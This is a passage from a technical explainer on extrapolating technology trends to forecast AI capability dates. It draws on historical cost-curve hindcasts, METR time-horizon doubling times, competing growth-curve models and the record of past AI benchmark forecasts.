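Uncertainty about the drift makes the late tail longer still. Lee and Whitmore show that if the true drift is away from the threshold, the chance of ever reaching it is exp(−2Gμ/K²), where μ is now the speed of the movement away. With DRAM's volatility and a log cost that rises by 0.05 a year, the chance of ever seeing a tenfold fall is about 20 per cent. Five years of data can't quite exclude a drift in the wrong direction. If every drift seemed equally plausible beforehand and K is also an estimate, the DRAM figures leave about a 3 per cent chance that the true drift in costs isn't downward. Any chance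 of never reaching the threshold makes the average waiting time infinite, so a forecaster has to report the median and other percentiles instead.

### What AI records do to the assumptions

The same formulas apply to a quantity that rises, such as METR's time horizon, with G as the logarithm of the ratio of the target to the current level. However, METR's record is very short. When it released Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 models, 11 of them the best of their time, and none from before 2023. That gives two full yearly changes, too few to use the correction for an estimated K. A trend that goes back to 2019 has about six yearly changes, but METR had to keep the old version's estimates for the first three models.

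METR put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. For a gap of four doublings, that means a wait of 14 to 21 months. But METR calculated the interval by resampling tasks and attempts, so it describes how the estimate might change with different tasks. It doesn't account for future shocks, or for the chance that the past few years were unusually good or bad for AI research. The range of plausible dates must therefore be wider than 14 to 21 months, but the record is too short to show by how much.

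Measurement error in the latest model's horizon can matter even more, because it affects both the gap and the rate. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had one of 320 minutes. Farmer and Lafond's method, which uses only the two end points, gives a doubling time of about 151 days. At that rate, models would reach a horizon of 85 hours, 16 times that of Opus 4.5, in 20 months. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. The wait would be 28 months if the true horizon were 170 minutes, because the remaining gap would be larger and past growth slower, and 12 months if it were 729 minutes.

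A timing error common to all tasks, like the one ErnestScribbler considered, matters less because it affects only the gap. Other errors mainly affect the newest models. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and earlier models' by less. Such a correction changes the estimated drift as well as the gap.

The regression line uses every model, so it depends less on the last one. It also handles measurement errors better. If METR overestimates one model's horizon, the mistake doesn't carry over to the next model, whereas a real advance in training methods usually does. AI records contain both kinds of variation, so a forecaster who treats all of it as lasting will overestimate K and make the range of dates too wide.

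Keeping only the best model to date has the opposite effect. The record can never fall, so it hides bad shocks and makes progress look smoother than it is. The first-passage distribution still applies, since a walk and its highest point so far reach any new level at the same moment. *On competing risk and degradation processes* uses this property to model equipment that fails when accumulated wear reaches a limit. If the limit is unknown, the failure time follows a mixture of inverse Gaussian distributions, one for each possible limit. Forecasters face the same problem when they don't know which time horizon an automated coder requires.

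New measurements also arrive at irregular intervals. METR warns that its list isn't a complete record of the most capable models, and in May 2026 the list had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. When a leading model is missing, progress seems to stop and then jump. A forecaster who divides the record into equal periods has to fill these gaps with assumptions, so the estimate of K partly reflects those assumptions.

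Finally, the formula assumes the drift stays the same. Because of the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, a system whose ability grew steadily would move through that range quickly and then appear to slow down. In a random walk fitted to the horizons, this would show up as a run of positive shocks followed by a run of negative ones, even though the pace of AI research had not changed.

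## What historical technology data show about extrapolation

Records of AI progress are too short to show whether a random walk with drift describes them well. Cost records for other technologies go back decades, and researchers have used them to make thousands of forecasts from earlier data and check them against later data.

### The Performance Curve Database

Most of the evidence comes from the Performance Curve Database, a public collection at the Santa Fe Institute. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013, *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*) assembled it from research articles, government reports and market studies. They measured progress by the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, such as a kilowatt-hour of electricity. A technology qualified if its unit kept the same function over time and its record covered both cost and production for at least ten years without a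 gap. They included every qualifying record they could find, which gave them 62 technologies.

Farmer and Lafond added a few other records and removed near-duplicates, which left 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer and polystyrene. They kept only the 53 whose costs had fallen fast enough, relative to their yearly fluctuations, to make a flat trend unlikely (a one-sided test at the 10 per cent level).

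For each technology, they put themselves in a past year, calculated the drift from the five latest yearly changes, and forecast the cost for every later year in the record, up to 20 years ahead. Then they moved forward a year and repeated the process. This produced 6,391 forecasts. They used only five changes because that left more years to forecast, not because they thought it gave the best results.

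The number of possible forecasts grows roughly with the square of a record's length, so a few long records account for a large share of them. About a fifth of the forecasts (1,270) come from the 79-year record for American milk. Giving every technology equal weight did not materially change the results.

### How large the errors were

The simplest form of the error formula in the previous section underestimated forecast errors. Actual squared errors were about twice as large as it predicted, so a typical error was about 40 per cent larger. The most likely cause is autocorrelation, the carry-over of shocks from one year to the next. Averaging prices over each calendar year can produce some of it artificially.

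When Farmer and Lafond assumed that 63 per cent of each year's shock carried over into the next, the predicted errors matched the actual ones well for almost every forecast distance from one to 20 years. To check the match, they simulated thousands of sets of records with the same lengths, drifts and volatilities as the real ones, and hindcast those too. The real errors differed from the predicted distribution no more than chance would explain. With a carry-over of 25 per cent, a difference as large as the real one appeared in at most about 1 per cent of simulations.

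However, they chose a carry-over of 63 per cent because it fitted the errors, so the formula's match to their overall size doesn't count as a successful prediction. The better evidence for the formula is that this one adjustable number fitted 20 different forecast distances, with errors growing with distance much as the formula predicts. When the researchers estimated the carry-over directly from the individual records, it averaged only about 25 per cent, so something besides the measured carry-over was making forecasts worse. Occasional changes in the drift are a plausible cause, since several of the records contain obvious structural breaks, which the formula does not model. The two researchers leave open whether their model is correctly specified.

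Drifts were still fairly stable overall. Forecasts improved as the window grew from four yearly changes to 16, which is what we would expect if the drift stays constant. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias in either direction. Beyond that, progress tended to be slower than forecast, but few records are long enough to test this.

These results suggest that most of the 53 technologies were not on the upper part of the S-curve that technologies are commonly believed to follow, with fast progress in the middle of their lives and slow progress at the end. If they had been, the forecasts would have been too optimistic much sooner than 11 years ahead. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018), which applies such trends to business strategy, cites supporting work by Magee and colleagues, who found that performance improves by 3.1 to 65 per cent a year, depending on the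 field, but that each field's rate stays roughly the same over time. Steady trends in cost are not evidence against an S-curve in benchmark scores, because that curve is caused by the limited range of the test.

Farmer and Lafond also used their method to turn a gap into a date. They imagined a rival to solar panels that cost a third as much in 2013 and wasn't getting cheaper. The gap in log cost was the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.10. The log cost of solar panels fell by an average of 0.10 a year, so at that rate they would become the cheaper option after 11 years, in 2024. The forecast was based on 33 yearly changes, but it still left about a 5 per cent chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

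### Faster technologies are also more volatile

Across the 53 technologies, volatility rises with the rate of improvement:

K = 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly fall in log cost

The fit is close (R² = 0.87), but only five of the technologies improved by more than 0.12 a year, so those five largely determine the slope. The table compares four of those five technologies and solar panels with the fitted line.

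| Technology | Yearly fall in log cost | Volatility on the fitted line | Actual volatility | Actual volatility ÷ yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.0 |
| Hard disks | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.6 |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| DRAM | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.8 |
| Solar panels | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.5 |

Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this relationship, but they suggested that investors may be trading risk against return, or that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations.

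The last column matters most for dates, because the error in a date depends on volatility divided by drift. On the fitted line, this ratio is 1.2 for a technology that improves by 0.05 a year and 0.8 for one that improves by 0.50. Progress that is ten times faster therefore reduces the uncertainty of a date five years away by only about a third, and faster progress reduces uncertainty mainly by bringing the date closer.

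### The technologies that dropped out

The 13 technologies that failed the test of improvement include crude oil, petrol, maize, cane sugar, gas pipelines and nuclear electricity. The log cost of nuclear electricity rose by an average of 0.13 a year.

A forecaster in the late 1950s could not have known how differently the costs of nuclear and solar power would change. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells were first put to practical use on a satellite in 1958. By 2013, solar panels had become about 2,330 times cheaper, while the cost of nuclear electricity had roughly doubled or tripled. For several decades, experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

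The test used each technology's whole record, including the years that the hindcasts were meant to predict. A technology that improved quickly for six years and then stalled for 20 could therefore fail the test, which would remove all the bad forecasts from its early years from the results. Farmer and Lafond repeated their analysis with random halves of the 53 technologies and found much the same pattern of errors, but that does not show how the pattern would have changed if they had included the other 13.

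The data had also been through an earlier round of selection. Lafond and colleagues warn of a strong sample bias, because the database draws on cost curves that someone thought worth publishing. A technology that companies abandoned after a few years would not have the ten-year record the database requires.

Selection matters more when forecasting a date than when forecasting a cost. If a cost has no trend, a forecaster who predicts that it will stay about the same may be nearly right. But forecasting when the cost will have fallen tenfold means dividing the required fall by the drift, so a drift near zero gives a date extremely far away.

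A forecaster might assume a 20 per cent chance that a trend stops at once, after which the cost fluctuates randomly with no drift. That chance is close to the share of technologies that failed the test (13 out of 66). For the tenfold fall in DRAM costs in the previous section, this assumption raises the median wait only from 4.8 years to 5.4, but it raises the 90th percentile from 7.6 years to about 80.

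The true chance could be well above or below 20 per cent. Several of the 13 are old commodities, which suggests the figure is too high for new technologies, but the database underrepresents failures, which suggests it is too low. Someone who forecasts from a recent trend therefore has to estimate how likely the trend is to last, and that estimate can't come from the hindcast because it covered technologies whose trends mostly did last.

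### Time or cumulative production

The forecasts so far use a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. The best-known alternative, Wright's law, comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft costs. It says that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The two laws give different forecasts when the rate of production changes. If factories double their output, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall faster, while Moore's law predicts that they will keep falling at the same rate.

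Nagy and colleagues compared six such laws on their 62 technologies. One used annual production, as a measure of economies of scale, and others combined two of the variables or added a time lag. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A law that used both time and cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers left it out of the final comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

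Moore's and Wright's laws give similar results because production also tends to grow exponentially. Suppose log cost falls by μ a year and log cumulative production rises by r a year. Then log cost falls by μ ÷ r for each unit increase in log production, which is Wright's law. For solar panels, μ was 0.121 and r was 0.318, which implies an exponent of 0.38, the same as the direct estimate. The price has fallen by about 23 per cent with each doubling of cumulative production.

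Lafond and colleagues hindcast 51 technologies and gave Wright's law the true future production as input, which a real forecaster would not know. Even with this large advantage, it did only slightly better than Moore's law. Cumulative production changes smoothly even when annual production fluctuates, so it adds little information beyond the date. An earlier study by Alberth found Wright's law far better, but most of the evidence since then suggests that the two laws perform about equally well.

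These data can't show whether Moore's law (costs fall with time) or Wright's law (costs fall with cumulative production) describes the cause. Production may lower costs through experience, but lower costs also raise demand and therefore production. Nagy and colleagues say that separating the two laws would require enough cases in which production did not grow exponentially, and their database has none. AI forecasters have a similar problem because, as long as computing power grows exponentially, a trend in time and a trend in computing power will fit past data about equally well.

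The rate of improvement under Wright's law can change too. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) finds that the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit has followed the law almost perfectly, except that the saving from each doubling of experience became larger around 2010. A forecast fitted to the data just before then would have predicted too slow a fall. In the study's central forecast, the cost falls from about $3,800 a kilogram today to $300 in 2040, provided that the mass sent into orbit keeps growing by 13.3 per cent a year.

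The forecaster also has to assume how far experience with one design, or in one region, helps the others. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) shows that cost projections for electrolysers, which split water to make hydrogen, can differ widely depending on this assumption, even with the same learning rate.

### Experts against models

A forecaster could also ask experts instead of using formulas. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested both approaches on six energy technologies. Experts gave ranges of possible future costs in structured interviews and surveys. The researchers also made forecasts with four models based on Moore's or Wright's law, using only data from before each forecast. They checked both sets against actual costs in 2019, at most ten years after the forecasts.

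The models' 5th-to-95th-percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, a climate research centre that took part. The experts were overconfident, and their forecasts for 2030 again had narrower ranges than the models'.

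Both methods predicted too little progress. Median forecasts were too high for five of the six technologies, probably because government policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. The six results are therefore not independent, since one change in policy could have made all of them wrong in the same direction. The researchers do not conclude that models generally forecast better than experts.

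Their result is the opposite of the long-range bias in Farmer and Lafond's hindcast, where progress was slower than forecast. The historical record therefore provides no standard correction for extrapolated dates.

Experts may be more useful when they describe a technology instead of estimating its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts how complex a technology's design was and how much each installation had to be customised. The researchers then looked up how quickly costs had fallen for similar technologies. When they tested the method on two kinds of solar power and on onshore wind, the projected cost ranges overlapped with 83 to 100 per cent of the actual costs.

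### Forecasts that named a year

Other studies score forecasts of when something will happen, which is closer to predicting the arrival of an AI capability. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) checked predictions that gave a year for an event. It counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side of that year, so a ten-year forecast could be off by up to three years. According to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), about 38 or 39 per cent of the forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of those further ahead did.

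The short-range figure is about what a volatile trend would produce. Under the error formula, a forecaster with five yearly changes has a 43 per cent chance of predicting the tenfold fall to within 30 per cent for DRAM, and a 68 per cent chance for transistors.

The formula can't explain the drop to 14 per cent. The permitted error grows in proportion to the forecast period, while the random-walk error grows slightly more slowly. A DRAM forecast 15 years ahead should therefore succeed about 51 per cent of the time, more often than one five years ahead. Something other than accumulated ordinary shocks must have made the long-range forecasts fail. One likely reason is that many of them predicted events, such as the introduction of a new kind of product, rather than points on a measured trend.

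Fye and colleagues found that forecasters overestimated how long a technology would take to arrive as often as they underestimated it. They examined nine features of forecasts, and only the method and the length of the forecast period had a significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, although the reason is unclear from the data.

Forecasts about computing also did well in Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. A panel of technologists later judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely, but about 80 per cent of those in computers and communication were correct. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that the magazine *MIT Technology Review* had predicted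 breakthroughs poorly. It suggests that computing may be easier to forecast because chips and other electronic components improve steadily over decades, so a forecaster can watch for when a product built from them becomes affordable.

Kott and Perconti judged long-range forecasts more favourably. They extracted 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020 from five works published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists made 637 assessments of whether the predictions had come true, and overall accuracy was quite high.

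But the scoring was generous. A prediction counted as entirely true if the technology had passed its tests, was on sale or was in experimental use anywhere in the world by 2020. The assessors could give partial credit, and the researchers had already excluded vague statements. A prediction for 2020 counted as a success even if the technology arrived in 2001, although a forecaster who had named 2020 as the arrival year would have been 19 years off. The study is good evidence that experts can tell which technologies will exist within a generation, but much weaker evidence that they can tell when each one will arrive.

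### From costs to AI capabilities

AI benchmark trends are harder to extrapolate than cost trends, first because a point on an exam is a less stable unit than a kilowatt-hour. Cost records can have unstable units too, since television sets improved greatly while the database tracked only their cost. Farmer and Lafond think better units would make technology forecasts more accurate, so forecasts based on less stable units will probably have larger errors than those in their hindcast.

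Costs also have no limit equivalent to a test's maximum score, so a random walk with constant drift can describe them for decades. It cannot do the same for raw percentage scores, so the historical evidence applies better to log-odds and time horizons.

The hardest difference to correct for is what the threshold means. If solar panels become cheaper than a rival, a forecast about their cost has come true. But an AI that reaches a 160-hour time horizon may still be unable to do a month of real work, and cost records can't be used to test whether it can. The closest AI equivalent to the database would be the price of getting a fixed score on a fixed test. That price would have a stable unit and no ceiling, but it would measure how cheap an existing ability had become, not when a new one would arrive.

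The historical data can still give a rough idea of how uncertain an AI date should be. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows by 1.19 a year in natural log terms, faster than any technology in the database. If the straight-line relationship between speed and volatility continues that far, the yearly volatility is 0.92. Farmer and Lafond's curved fit, with an R² of 0.73, gives 0.57.

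In the earlier example, the predicted wait for the rise from 10 hours to 160 at this rate was 28 months. Estimating the drift from six yearly changes gives a standard error of about 17 months at the higher volatility and 10 months at the lower. A carry-over of 63 per cent adds about a fifth to each. Both standard errors hold only if the trend continues.

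## Choosing the rate of progress

The 28-month wait in that example comes from a doubling time of seven months, METR's figure for 2019 to 2025. Fitting the trend to a later part of the same record gives a shorter doubling time and an earlier date. The date also changes if the doubling time is shrinking or growing.

### Doubling times for different periods

The table applies six estimates to the same gap. In every row, the best time horizon in December 2026 is 40 hours (a work week) and the threshold is 2,000 hours (a work year), which is 5.6 doublings away.

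| Models included | Task set | Doubling time | Wait | Arrival date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | Time Horizon 1.0 | 196 days | 36 months | December 2029 |
| From 2023 | Time Horizon 1.0 | 165 days | 31 months | July 2029 |
| From 2023 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 24 months | December 2028 |
| From 2024 | Time Horizon 1.0 | 109 days | 20 months | August 2028 |
| From 2024 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 16 months | April 2028 |
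| Recent models | November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 20 months | August 2028 |

The first five doubling times are from METR's January 2026 release of Time Horizon 1.1, and the sixth is from Faisal's report on the November update. On Time Horizon 1.0, starting the fit in 2024 instead of 2019 brings the arrival date forward by 16 months. For version 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Switching from version 1.0 to 1.1 brings the arrival date forward by four to seven months.

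Estimates of the doubling time over short periods are unstable. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put it at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025, against 210 days historically. Five months later, METR estimated 109 days for the two years together on the same task set, which is shorter than ryan_greenblatt's estimate for either year. METR's fit included models from autumn 2025, such as Claude Opus 4.5, and with so few models in the period, one or two new ones can change the slope considerably.

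### The update of November 2026

METR's latest measurements put the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at a time horizon of about a work week. They rely on the much longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added to the test.

Most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, ErnestScribbler found, but would hardly change the doubling time. An error that grows with task length would change it more. Suppose the best horizon appears to rise from 5 hours to 40, three doublings, in just under 11 months. If METR's estimates are right for five-hour tasks but double the true times for 40-hour tasks, the horizon has really doubled only twice, and the doubling time is 5.4 months instead of 3.6.

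The update also includes tasks that call for judgement, but too few to estimate a separate doubling time. In one of them, models design AI evaluations for METR's staff to mark. A year ago every model scored "clearly below the bar", and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 has now reached "borderline above the bar", according to Faisal. Two verbal grades are not enough to extrapolate from, so the 3.6-month doubling time applies only to work that a program can check.

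### If each doubling takes less time than the last

The calculations so far assume that the doubling time stays constant. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, which accompanied a detailed scenario of AI development from the AI Futures Project, also allowed it to change. The forecast started from March 2025, when the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an 80 per cent time horizon of 15 minutes, and put the current doubling time at 4.5 months.

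Take 167 hours, a month of full-time work, as the threshold. Going from 15 minutes to 167 hours takes 9.4 doublings, or about 42 months at a constant 4.5 months each. Now suppose that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. If D is the first doubling time, r the ratio of each doubling time to the last, and n the number of doublings, then:

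time to arrival = D × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before (r = 0.9), the wait is 45 × (1 − 0.9^9.4), or about 28 months, and the arrival date is July 2027. If each doubling takes 10 per cent longer (r = 1.1), the wait is about 65 months and the arrival date is August 2030. A constant pace gives September 2028.

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the wait with r = 0.9 can never exceed 45 months. On this curve, AI reaches every time horizon, however long, by December 2028. This growth is faster than exponential, because an exponential curve never becomes infinite, and the wait to reach a target on it grows without limit as the target rises.

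The threshold also matters much less on such a curve. Eli Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder, an AI that does all the coding work of a company's best engineer much faster and cheaper, would need a horizon of ten years. His 80 per cent range ran from one month to 1,200 years.

| Time per doubling | Wait for one month | Wait for ten years | Wait for 1,200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
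| 10 per cent less each time | 28 months | 37 months | 41 months |
| Constant | 42 months | 73 months | 104 months |
| 10 per cent more each time | 65 months | 168 months | 365 months |

Lifland's very large uncertainty about the threshold changes the arrival date by about a year if doubling times shrink, and by 25 years if they lengthen. The initial doubling time was also uncertain. AI 2027 gives it an 80 per cent range of 2.5 to 9 months, which puts the one-month threshold 23 to 84 months away even if the doubling time stays constant.

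### Reasons to expect faster-than-exponential growth

The main theoretical argument starts from an observation in the AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* that people's skill doesn't seem to depend much on the length of a task. A good programmer can write both short and long programs, and a poor one can write neither. Some people lose concentration on long projects, but no human programmer has a time horizon the way an AI model does.

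If AI systems acquire the same general skill, they should at some point stop failing on tasks merely because those are long. Planning a project, keeping track of it and correcting mistakes may take much the same skills over a year as over a month, so a system that can manage a month-long project would need to learn little more to manage a year-long one. Each doubling of the time horizon would then be easier than the last. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish when progress will speed up or by how much. The time horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially at some point whether AI matched people at every task length in 2028 or in 2045.

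AI might also speed up the research that improves it. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The measurements themselves also show evidence of acceleration. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the horizon on Time Horizon 1.1 rose from 3.5 minutes to 60, or one doubling every 5.7 months. It then rose to 320 minutes with Opus 4.5 in November 2025, or one doubling every 3.7 months. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes can't explain this, because it should have made the earlier period look faster. But given METR's wide interval for Opus 4.5, the later doubling time could be anywhere between 2.5 and 6 months.

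### Reasons to expect a constant doubling time

METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons of models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line, on which the horizon grows by the same number of minutes each year, or a hyperbola, on which it becomes infinite at a finite date. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's method doesn't build this result in, because it estimates the horizons without using the models' release dates. The comparison ended in March 2025, so it provides little evidence about whether growth has sped up since.

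A simple model of errors shows why growth might be exponential. Suppose a task consists of many steps, and a system must get every step right, with the same probability of success at each. At 99 per cent per step, its chance of finishing falls to one half after about 69 steps, and at 99.5 per cent, after about 138. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task the system can finish, so if better training halves the error rate at regular intervals, the time horizon will double at regular intervals. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) cites research by Sinha and colleagues in which ever smaller gains in accuracy per step produced exponential growth in task length.

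Under this model, the pattern could break in either direction. A system that notices and repairs its own mistakes doesn't need to get every step right, so its horizon could grow faster than its error rate falls. But if the last few errors are the hardest to remove, each halving of the error rate will take longer than the one before.

### An S-curve in the time horizon

Ge and his co-authors argue that growth could soon level off. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared. METR had rejected a logistic curve, partly because it saw no slowdown in the data. Its other reason was that the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings.

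The logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but this comparison favours the logistic curve because the two fits minimised different errors. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes, so a ten-minute miss counted equally for a model with a five-minute horizon and one with a three-hour horizon, and the result depended mostly on the latest few models. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, where a miss by a factor of two counts equally at any length. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested every curve on the data they had fitted it to.

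A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. In the paper's data, the best models just before and after the June 2025 inflection point had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the ceiling was near 200 minutes. Opus 4.6 passed that level in the month the paper came out, even at the low end of METR's interval.

Their second model treats a system's horizon as the product of two abilities, one from the base language model and one from reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem before it answers. Each ability follows its own S-curve, with an inflection point in November 2024 for the base curve and June 2026 for the reasoning curve. The combined forecast was close to METR's until about July 2026, then flattened.

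That prediction did not come true either, since METR's November measurements show horizons of about a work week and no break in the exponential trend. But the paper's mathematical argument doesn't depend on those dates. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of several evenly spaced S-curves first grows exponentially, then slows each time one of the components passes its inflection point, and levels off after the last. On this view, a long exponential trend needs new breakthroughs to replace those that are running out. A forecaster who extends the trend assumes that they will keep coming, which can't be established from the past record alone.

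### Why the data don't settle the shape

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a critical reanalysis of Time Horizon 1.1, fitted four curves to the logarithm of the horizon: a straight line (which means exponential growth), a quadratic, a power law and a curve that saturates. All four fitted the existing data equally well. The 95 per cent range for reaching a horizon of 125 years was June 2031 to October 2033 with the straight line and July 2028 to March 2032 with the quadratic.

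In the AI 2027 example, the curves are hard to tell apart early on. After one year, the horizon would be 84 minutes if each doubling took 10 per cent longer than the one before, 95 minutes at a constant pace, and 115 minutes if each took 10 per cent less time. The highest of these is less than 40 per cent above the lowest, although the arrival dates for a month-long task are more than three years apart. METR (2026) describes its error bars as historically about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, but they probably still can't detect such a small difference.

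After two years, the three horizons would be about 6, 10 and 38 hours, a large enough difference to measure if the test has enough long tasks. By then, a good part of the wait predicted by the fastest curve would already have passed.

A small number of tasks can also distort the trend's apparent shape. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for leading models in 2025, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon significantly. A company could gain those successes by training its model on similar machine learning and cybersecurity problems. If several companies did so in the same year, the trend would appear to speed up without a comparable gain in general ability.

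Complex forecasting models also have this problem. The AI Futures Project's main model has 33 parameters, one of which sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR reported that changing this parameter alone could move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, he argued that the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the parameter's value, and that more direct measures such as uplift could narrow the range much further.

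Kwa's alternative has eight parameters and doesn't use the time horizon. It assumes that more efficient software and more computing power let AI do a growing share of research tasks, and its median date for automating 99 per cent of AI research and development is in 2032. The model is easier to check, but it still depends on numbers that nobody has measured well, and Kwa calls his parameter values educated guesses. The results are most sensitive to how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how much extra capability it takes to automate further tasks.

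### When a recent window is justified

A short, recent window is better if the rate of progress has changed permanently, and a long one is better if the apparent change is noise. The strongest evidence for a change comes from Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It fitted eight curves to the early part of four capability records, predicted the later part, then added one more observation and repeated the test. It judged the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the next six months. This is a fairer test than fitting all the data at once, because a more flexible curve doesn't score better for fitting past noise.

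On three of the records (the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), the best forecasts came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to the rest. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance, followed by progress two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test supports a speed-up but doesn't determine the exact rate.

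The fourth record, from a coding test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The test allows a model only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions, but also notes that the record has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably. The three records that did speed up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train on the results. Forecasters have much weaker grounds for using the recent rate to predict dates for work that is harder to check.

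A break in the trend is more credible when it has a known cause, because anyone who splits a chart where the line appears to bend will find a large difference between the two parts, even in a random walk. The September 2024 release of OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model on METR's list, is a reason to split the record there.

OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-4o, came out in May 2024 and had a horizon of about 5 minutes. From GPT-2 to GPT-4o the horizon doubled every 8.7 months, and from GPT-4o to November 2026 it doubled about every 3.4 months. In natural logs, the growth rate rose from 0.95 to about 2.5 a year. If progress were a random walk with a volatility of 0.57 or 0.92, the two estimates from the technology records, the standard error of the difference in growth rates would be 0.44 or 0.71. The difference of 1.5 is between 2 and 3.5 standard errors, which is considerable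 evidence for a real change, although the comparison mixes measurements from different task sets.

None of this shows that the faster rate will last. Companies may have sped up progress by greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from success and failure on many problems. If so, gains could slow once that training takes up a large share of their computing power and they can no longer expand it cheaply. This hardly matters for a threshold one or two doublings away, so the recent rate is the sensible choice there. For a distant threshold, a forecaster should allow for a return to the older rate. In the example of 40 to 2,000 hours, if the doubling time stays at 3.6 months for one more year and then goes back to 196 days, AI reaches the threshold after 27 months, in March 2029, seven months later than if the recent rate continues.

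## How forecasts from AI benchmark trends have scored

Since 2021, several groups have published dated, numerical forecasts of AI test results, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened. Most give a score for a fixed day, so the error is in percentage points or hours. To convert the error into time, we can find when the forecaster expected the score that systems reached. If the forecaster expected 50 per cent in 2025 and a system reached it in 2022, the result came three years early. Where forecasters also gave a range, we can check whether its width was right, because an 80 per cent range should contain the result about four times in five.

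### The misses of 2021 and 2022

In August 2021, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems that his own research group had compiled. The best system at the time scored 6.9 per cent on it. Professional forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accuracy, predicted what the best score on each benchmark would be in June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

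Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares the first round of forecasts with the results. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH to be 12.7 per cent by 30 June 2022, but it was 50.3. They expected 57.1 per cent on MMLU, and the best score was about 68. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Their central forecast for MATH did not pass 50 per cent until 2025, so that score came about three years early. The 11-point error on MMLU equals about a year of progress at the average rate from 2020 to 2024.

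The size of the MATH error was partly a coincidence. Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, raised the record from about 7 per cent to 50.3 per cent on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the same forecast would have been almost six points too high. An error measured in time hardly depends on the closing date, which is a good reason to prefer that measure.

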